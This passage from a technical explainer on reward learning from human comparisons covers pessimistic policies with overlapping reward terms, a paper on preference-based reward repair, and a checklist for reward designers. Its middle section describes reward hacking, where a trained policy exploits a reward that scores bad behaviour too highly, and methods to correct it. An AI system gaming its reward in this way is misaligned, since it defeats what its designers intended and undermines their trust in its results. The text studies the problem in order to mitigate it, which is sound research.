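The second part is large when the option changes the terms in a way the comparisons rarely did. The table applies this to the report example, where one unit of effort can raise accuracy by 1 or references by 2. Leaving the report unchanged scores 0.

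| r | All effort on accuracy | All effort on references | Two thirds on accuracy, one third on references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.48 | 0.53 |

Without pessimism, the policy adds only references. At r = 0.1, it prefers the mixture, much as it did under the chi-squared penalty. If it had to choose a single activity, it would correctly choose accuracy. But at r = 0.2, a policy restricted to single activities would leave the report unchanged, even though people want it to work on accuracy.

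The main objection to caution is that it penalises the best behaviour along with the worst, because the comparisons contain few cases where accuracy rises without references. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy does well when the comparisons cover what a good policy would do, but they often don't when terms overlap. More comparisons reduce r, but those that separate accuracy from references also reduce the penalty on changing accuracy alone.

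### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to it. Each round of their method, preference-based reward repair, has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy.
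3. Fit a neural network g, and use the original reward plus g in the next round.

The fit adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. One keeps the correction g near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory in pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly. The correction therefore tends to lower the score of the rejected trajectory instead of raising the score of the preferred one. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common cause of reward hacking.

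Double-counted penalties cause the opposite error. In the two-crash example, the designer's reward gives crash A −13 and crash B −17, but the true values are −10 and −9, so A's score is 3 too low and B's is 8 too low. The method would tend to lower A's score further, which corrects the order of these two crashes but could push A below crashes that are worse than either. Both penalties weaken over the rounds, so later comparisons can correct this.

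Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks where the original reward leads to hacking: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. By the end of training, it matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and constraining the policy to stay near the reference policy. It also needed fewer comparisons. The trained policies did better than the reference policy in all four tasks.

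Both the new loss and the comparisons against a reference policy helped. With the ordinary loss, results were worse and less stable in every task. Without the comparisons, learning with the new loss was slower in every task except traffic.

In these experiments, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. A person would have to compare whole trajectories, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task. On that task, a policy trained for much longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse again. Each result averages three runs. The original rewards failed mainly because they left out or misjudged something that mattered, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of overlapping terms. The final policy is guaranteed to at least match the reference only with unlimited data and error-free answers.

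The repair also makes the reward harder to understand, because the original weights stay the same while the network changes the total in ways an engineer can't read from a table. If the cause is a double count that the designer could remove by redefining a term, doing so takes less work and leaves a reward that people can check.

### An order of work for a designer

1. Write down which outcomes each term measures. Split shared parts into their own terms where the measurements allow it.
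2. Calculate variance inflation factors from the feature differences, then refit on resampled comparisons and look for weights that change sign.
3. For each pair of terms with unstable weights, ask whether a policy could change one without the other. If it couldn't, merge them.
4. If it could, collect comparisons that set the terms against each other, and ask people which features mattered.
5. Use a penalty or principal components only for the uncertainty that remains, and record what they assume about the division of weight.
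6. Train a cautious policy and have people compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. If they disagree with the learned reward, add the new comparisons and refit. If the disagreement persists, go back to the terms, or repair the reward directly if nobody can measure the missing outcome.
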